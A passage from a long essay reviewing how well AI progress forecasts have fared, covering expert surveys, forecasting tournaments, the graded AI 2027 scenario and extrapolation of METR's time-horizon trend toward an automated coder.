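About 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey, answered the same questions in 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If those probabilities had been right, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

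| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
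| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Some of the milestones in the 2022 survey, including the first two in the table, had already been reached, yet the researchers put them years in the future. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already been done. But that can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had placed four to ten years away.

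The 2016 researchers may have been lucky. Alexander thinks people in both surveys gave answers that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one and about fifty for a very hard one. Those answers were about right in 2016. By 2022 the harder tasks were months away, but respondents still gave nearly the same numbers of years. The median predicted date for a typical task moved three years later between the surveys, though a group with no new information should have kept the same date.

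Some answers in 2016 also seemed improvised. Researchers gave 2020 as the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying unfamiliar images, but they also put the chance that it could do so by 2026 at 50%. The last row of the table also makes the record somewhat less balanced. In 2023 nobody could yet judge the 2066 forecast for publishable theorems, which turned out to be forty years too late.

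The researchers were also poor at judging which milestones would come first. The correlation between the order they predicted in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, far below the correlations for the thesis students and METR's programmers. Multiplying every predicted time by the same number would have helped the students, but it couldn't have corrected the 2022 survey forecasts, because the researchers didn't know which tasks were hard.

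### Practised forecasters and the surprise in mathematics

AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, so people who are good at forecasting might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), recruiting 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on AI and other possible causes of catastrophe. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the organisers asked for detailed reasons and rewarded accuracy. For questions that would take decades to settle, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

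One of the shorter-term questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math competition for high-school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Both groups underestimated progress on this and three other AI tests that the institute later checked, and the superforecasters were further off.

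Forecasters' general skill apparently carries over only partly to AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. Metaculus's combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession both overall and on the AI questions, but the advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large. Open Philanthropy studied a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that participants had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems.

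The largest misses came soon afterwards and were again in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered the latest survey in the AI Impacts series. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, thirty years ahead, which fits Platt's law. An OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

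Other forecasters did better, but still not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in another Forecasting Research Institute project gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2027. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

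A single success doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the medians hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the panel's experts gave at least even odds by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. The first group now looks much better informed.

### Todd's scores for the last eighteen months

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what had happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He had underestimated it too, although he had expected more progress than most. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have forecast quite well.

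Some of the forecasts he checked were these:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
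| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters were off by months on revenue, while the mathematics forecasts were off by years. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were nearly there in September 2026. He had also assumed that a system could do well on hard problems with known answers long before it could solve open ones, but the two abilities came within weeks of each other.

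### Forecasts that were close or too early

Not everyone underestimated progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people had forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of that year. Most of the respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
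|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, in large part because of the survey's timing. Shortly before 2025 began, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. People who responded later only had to predict how much further the score would rise.

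The respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated it partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even with the right one, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

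Company leaders' bolder predictions have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by September it had marked five as settled. Only the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four that failed were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction that AI would make radiologists unnecessary.

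These five forecasts were chosen because they were well publicized, so they don't show that company leaders are right 20% of the time, though they do show that recent errors went in both directions. Similarly, Simon's remarks don't represent the views of everyone who worked on AI in the 1960s. How accurate forecasts look also depends on when they are checked. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for 2025, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

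Forecasters also mostly agreed that AI wouldn't have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. But forecasters expected much weaker AI systems than the ones that arrived, so they may have been right about the economy partly by luck. Someone who had known how good the systems would be might have forecast larger effects.

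### Grading a whole scenario

Most forecasts cover a single quantity. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors, described month by month how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, with figures for benchmarks, computing power, revenue and much else. Readers can therefore check whether events are following the scenario, and how fast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) assigns each prediction a pace. If the scenario had a quantity reaching some level in 12 months and it took 16, the pace is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% by averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered too much weight for one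 subject.

By August the estimate had changed a little. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, gave a pace of 70% to 90%, again depending on the choice of measures and averaging method. This is a very good result, given that people had called the scenario wildly aggressive and that 2027 was only its authors' most likely year.

The scenario overestimated some developments and underestimated others, which the average doesn't show. In the scenario, the leading company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion, according to Todd. The authors consider their forecast of rising public concern about AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. They had also expected China to combine its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and to their knowledge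 it hadn't. The leading companies' security against spies and hackers was also worse than in the scenario.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that one central measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, had moved ahead of the scenario. Using estimates from METR, the group calculated that the speedup had already reached a level the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Three months earlier, the same group had counted this measure among those furthest behind. The average pace over sixteen months is evidently a poor guide to the next three.

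### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and when he wrote his early forecasts he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Many of those forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose that a capability index used to rise by 8 points a year but has recently risen by 16. A forecaster who averages the two rates expects a rise of 18 points over the next eighteen months. The actual rise will be 24 points if the faster trend continues and 12 if the older one returns, so the forecast will be six points off in either case.

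Averaging the two trends wasn't clearly a mistake. If both are equally likely, the average keeps the expected error small, while a forecast based only on the new trend will sometimes be badly wrong. It would be better to state both possibilities, as in "either about 12 or about 24", so that readers can see what the uncertainty is about and what evidence would settle it. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to a third possibility, that progress would speed up again.

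His other error was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. On many tests, it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again near 100%. A system may therefore improve steadily for a long time while its score hardly changes, and then seem to improve suddenly.

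Converting scores to odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, makes the steady improvement visible. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 90% means odds of 9. On a logistic curve, the most common kind of S-shaped curve, the odds multiply by the same factor every year.

On FrontierMath, extrapolating the odds of a correct answer gives a much closer forecast than extrapolating the score. The best score rose from 2% when the 2025 survey opened to 40.7% at the end of that year. A straight line through those points adds about 39 points a year and reaches 70% by the end of September 2026. The odds, meaning the share of correct answers divided by the share of incorrect ones, rose from 0.020 to 0.69, a factor of about 34 in a year. Nine more months at that rate multiply the odds by 14, to about 9.6, or a score of 91%. The actual score was 94%.

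The calculation is less impressive if the forecaster starts from o3's 24%. The odds then only doubled in 2025, and the same method gives 55% for September 2026. Knowing the right curve doesn't help much when the starting score is uncertain. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, although there has been less time for those forecasts to be proved wrong.

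Overconfidence has made many errors in AI forecasts worse. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. For a question on programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show, two years before the answer was known, that his readers were overconfident.

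### How much the scores can tell us

Some of the evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too slow reflects when their forecasts were graded. In October, Todd checked forecasts for the end of 2026. The $90 billion forecast for revenue had already proved too low, but no forecast could be proved too high until the year ended. That includes his own forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too optimistic. Similarly, Alexander concluded that none of the milestones in the 2022 survey arrived late. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest of the survey's 32 median dates was 2024, so no other result was possible.

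This bias can create a lopsided count, but it can't explain the size of the errors. Forecasting a score of 32% when the actual score was 94% would be a large error no matter when it was measured.

The count of misses is also less impressive than it looks because the forecasts overlap. If AI systems improve faster than expected, then scores in mathematics, scores in programming and company revenues will all tend to come in high together. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey. Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors in n forecasts all correlate with each other at r, their average is only as reliable as that of

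n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. So the last two years may have supplied one or two real tests of whether forecasters are too slow, even though they produced dozens of misses.

Forecasting questions often use benchmarks because they give a clear number, but benchmarks are also what AI companies work hardest to improve. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench give quick, clean feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Few forecasts have been tested on messier abilities, such as managing a year-long project, because hardly anyone measures them.

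The biggest limitation of this evidence is that the scored forecasts are mostly shorter than the ones people care about most. Nearly all of the recent scores cover one to four years. Simon's 1965 forecast took twenty years to be proven wrong, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the first seven years well but did terribly on theorems. Nobody made a large set of careful thirty-year forecasts about AI thirty years ago, so there is none to grade yet.

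Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't seem to show who is right about the long range. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines expect scores to rise as fast as everyone else does. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expected it around 2031. They disagree mainly about how much a high score proves.

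## Can a measured trend be extended to a level no system has reached?

Most tests don't help forecasters judge how far away AGI is, because they have a maximum score and nobody knows how much further AI must go after reaching it. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, in human working time, and has no maximum. A forecaster can therefore measure how fast the horizon is growing, decide what length would be enough, and calculate when the trend will reach it.

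### From test results to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can check the result. Once every task has a human time, METR runs an AI agent six times on each one, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

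chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR originally reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Fitting the curve to these two points gives b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 20% of tasks that take people twelve and a half hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take them about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

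A 50% horizon of two hours describes an average success rate across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

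### How fast have horizons grown?

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released version 1.1 of the test, which had 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time depends on the tasks and on where the trend line starts:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
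|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for the oldest systems) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the faster growth in the last column comes from the change of tasks. With the new tasks, METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

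Measuring the trend over shorter periods gives different doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

The individual measurements show how far the horizon has moved, and how uncertain it has become. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others from version 1.1:

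| System | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

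A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

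The best systems crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain the growth over the next year, when the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. It doubled roughly every three months in that period, and by Fithian's analysis those doublings were the harder ones.

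### When the tests run out

A test can only place a system's horizon accurately if it includes enough tasks that the system fails. By February 2026, METR (2026) called even version 1.1 "nearly saturated". The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve because the test had too few long tasks left to distinguish a 6-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

When tasks are scarce, the results also depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. In a 2026 note, METR reports that correcting a fitting mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. In May, after version 1.1 had been able to measure the best systems for a little over three months, METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

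Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on longer tasks takes more money and time. If METR wanted thirty month-long tasks (167 working hours each) and paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each one, the human times would cost about $1.5 million. For thirty year-long tasks they would cost about $18 million, and the results would take a year to arrive, during which the horizon would double three times at the recent pace. Kokotajlo worried in late 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters would then be unable to check the trend in the years when they most need to.

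### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation takes one line:

time = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. This example starts in May 2026 with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, roughly the record that spring. A working month is 167 hours, a working year 2,000 and three working years 6,000.

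| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| One year | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| Three years | 10.9 | 44 months (January 2030) | 76 months (September 2032) |

Fast growth limits how much an error in the current horizon shifts a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data weren't available to test for one possible bias. If METR timed more skilled people on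 the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured growth rate would be wrong.

The choice between doubling times is a much bigger problem, even over a single year. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra wrote in March that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, near the top of her range, though on a different set of tasks. A four-month doubling time would have given 48 hours for the end of the year. Extending the trend was reasonable, but Cotra's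 forecast gave too much weight to its older, slower part.

Over several years, the table could be wrong because growth speeds up or slows down, the tests don't track real work, or the required horizon is a bad guess. More tasks would help with the first two problems but can't show what horizon is enough.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

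4 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

The one-month horizon arrives after 18 months instead of 23, the one-year horizon after 25 instead of 37, and the three-year horizon after 27 instead of 44. As the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches 40 months but never exceeds it, so the system passes every finite horizon, even a million years, by September 2029.

The argument for such a curve is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must start growing faster than exponentially before it arrives. It also seems plausible that later doublings are easier. Someone who can run a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, while going from one hour to two may require planning and self-correction that short tasks don't.

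The answer depends on what a very long horizon means. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had been failing to prove it for more than three centuries, so it would be strange to call the proof a seven-year task. METR's times come from people who succeeded. For tasks that most people never finish, an AI with a ten-year horizon might already be better than any person, and the horizon would never have to become infinite. The general argument also doesn't establish when doublings start getting shorter, or whether each takes 10% or 2% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months at 10%, but after 200 months at 2%.

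### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a timelines model that used a curve of this type to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that is as good as a company's best programmer and can run in many fast copies. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One of titotal's objections was that the current horizon hardly mattered to the forecast. The effect is easy to reproduce. If the 80% horizon in May 2026 had been one second instead of three hours, reaching the three-year horizon would take 24 doublings instead of 11. That would delay it by four and a half years at a constant four months per doubling, but by less than ten months on the accelerating curve above. The accelerating forecast barely changes when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of 11,000,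 so its date comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

He also found that the model's curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements when extended backwards in time, and that quite different curves fit the same few points. He found, too, that a graph shared by the scenario's team didn't come from the model. He thought the general arguments for a faster-than-exponential trend couldn't justify that particular curve.

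Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, acknowledged that some of these were mistakes and corrected them. He still defended faster-than-exponential growth on conceptual grounds, and argued that an explicit model with known flaws is a useful way to support a forecast. He had never fully trusted the model, whose median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030.

Titotal was right about the most important point, that the model was much less precise than it looked. The group's later work also supports him on some of the details. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the replacement, acknowledges that the old model had a bug and overlooked that improvements to AI software get harder to find. With median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential.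 The new one gives December 2031. Horizons have grown quickly since then, so the later date doesn't show that it was wrong to expect rapid progress, but the scenario's accelerating line was too steep at first. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo noted that this line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The best system had reached only about three hours by the following April.

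### Why the data can't settle the shape

The steady and accelerating curves are hard to tell apart while the answer would still be useful. Starting from 3.1 hours, steady four-month doublings give an 80% horizon of 25 hours after a year, while the accelerating curve gives 32. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 included values that differed by a factor of twelve, so a 30% difference would be too small to detect. After two years the curves give about 200 and 1,300 hours, a difference that would be easy to detect if there were tests with tasks that long.

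METR fitted several curves to its data on systems released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR didn't extend an S-shaped curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data could put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

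The speed-up since 2024 might be the start of a curve heading for infinity. Daniel Kokotajlo supports that idea in theory, but in December 2025 he thought it more likely that progress sped up because companies began spending far more on reinforcement learning around 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies can't multiply that spending as quickly once it makes up most of the cost of training. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, although nobody expects those to become infinite. *METR Time Horizons* draws a similar conclusion and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no slowdown yet, but it comes from a new set of tasks, and the last change of tasks altered the trend without any change in the systems.

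### How errors grow with distance

Forecasters have studied how far trends in other technologies can be extended. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected cost records for 53 technologies, including solar panels and computer hardware. They made thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only data available at the time, and checked how wrong the forecasts were.

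They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by the same average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast is

K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from estimating the average rate from a limited record. An error in that rate repeats every year, so the second term grows with the square of τ. The full version also allows one year's shocks to carry over into the next.

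Suppose a horizon's growth in a typical year differs from its average by half a doubling, so K is 0.5. In about two thirds of cases, the true horizon should then be within these factors of the forecast:

| Years ahead | With 7 years of data | With 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast of next year but matters a lot for one six years out. This makes it hard to choose between METR's trends, because the one since 2024 is probably more relevant but has less than three years of data, while the one since 2019 has a longer record.

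The largest error in the table is about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the faster rate. That seems too small, because choosing a four-month rather than a seven-month doubling time moves the three-year horizon by almost three years. The formula assumes that one average rate applies throughout the record and the forecast. If the rate has changed, or is about to, the formula gives a lower limit on the error. Farmer and Lafond also studied quantities that people can measure directly, such as the price of a solar panel, whereas an AI system's time horizon depends on estimates of how long a person would take to do the same work.

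The AI Futures Project uses a cruder rule, inspired by the Lindy effect, that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. Under this rule, the long-run trend would continue for another seven years from 2026, and the faster trend for less than three. That is long enough for the faster trend to reach the one-month horizon in the table above, but not the three-year one.

### Do the tests track real work?

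METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a clear definition of success, and they don't require knowing a project's history or dealing with colleagues. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. It has found similar growth rates in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of work is a hundred times shorter but grows just as quickly, it would reach any given level 27 months later at the faster rate.

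AI systems' time horizons seem much shorter on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam used the same systems' scores on a combined index of benchmarks to estimate the horizons METR would have measured for them. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems of September 2026, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, against about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

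The 26.7 hours is itself an extrapolation and may be too high. If the spring record of about three hours doubled every four months, it would reach only about seven hours by September, which is still more than thirty times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as written, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his article. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only about a third. The results at OpenAI roughly fit this pattern. Its agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon can't be far below that range, even though their 80% horizon is only minutes long.

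A constant gap wouldn't undermine the method much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds 20 months to every date in the four-month column. But Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap was widening. That would be a bigger problem if the finding holds up. Four months of data is too little to base another forecast on, but it is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of horizon grow at the same rate.

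METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI systems improved here too, as the newest were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations and those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. But because these grades are verbal, a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them and extend it.

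### What horizon would be enough?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project built a new model whose first stage predicts when an Automated Coder will exist. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster has to choose the 80% horizon such a system would need, and the model extends METR's trend to find how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) that would take. The model then estimates when a company will have that much, allowing for changes in spending, in the number of researchers and in how much AI helps them. Running the model thousands of times with different settings produces a range of dates.

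The forecast still depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was 2029. Replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one moved the median to 2034, or to 2030 if the exponential used the recent four-month doubling time.

Kokotajlo said he was nervous about relying so much on the trend, but he considered it the best single piece of evidence. Besides the shape of the curve and the cost of longer tests, his worries in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* included uneven skill among the people METR had timed, and a quirk of the fitted curve that can give a system a shorter horizon after it improves at some tasks. He was also unsure what horizon to require, and asked whether one month at 80% would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. Those answers are ten doublings apart, which would take more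 than three years even at the faster rate.

Kokotajlo had set the required horizon at three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. At Kokotajlo's new rate, lowering the required horizon brings the forecast forward by about six months. The change may have been sensible, but measuring systems' horizons could not have shown him what horizon to require.

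Their median dates for the Automated Coder have moved like this:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

By August, the group wrote that its original method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The group added two other ways to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extends the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

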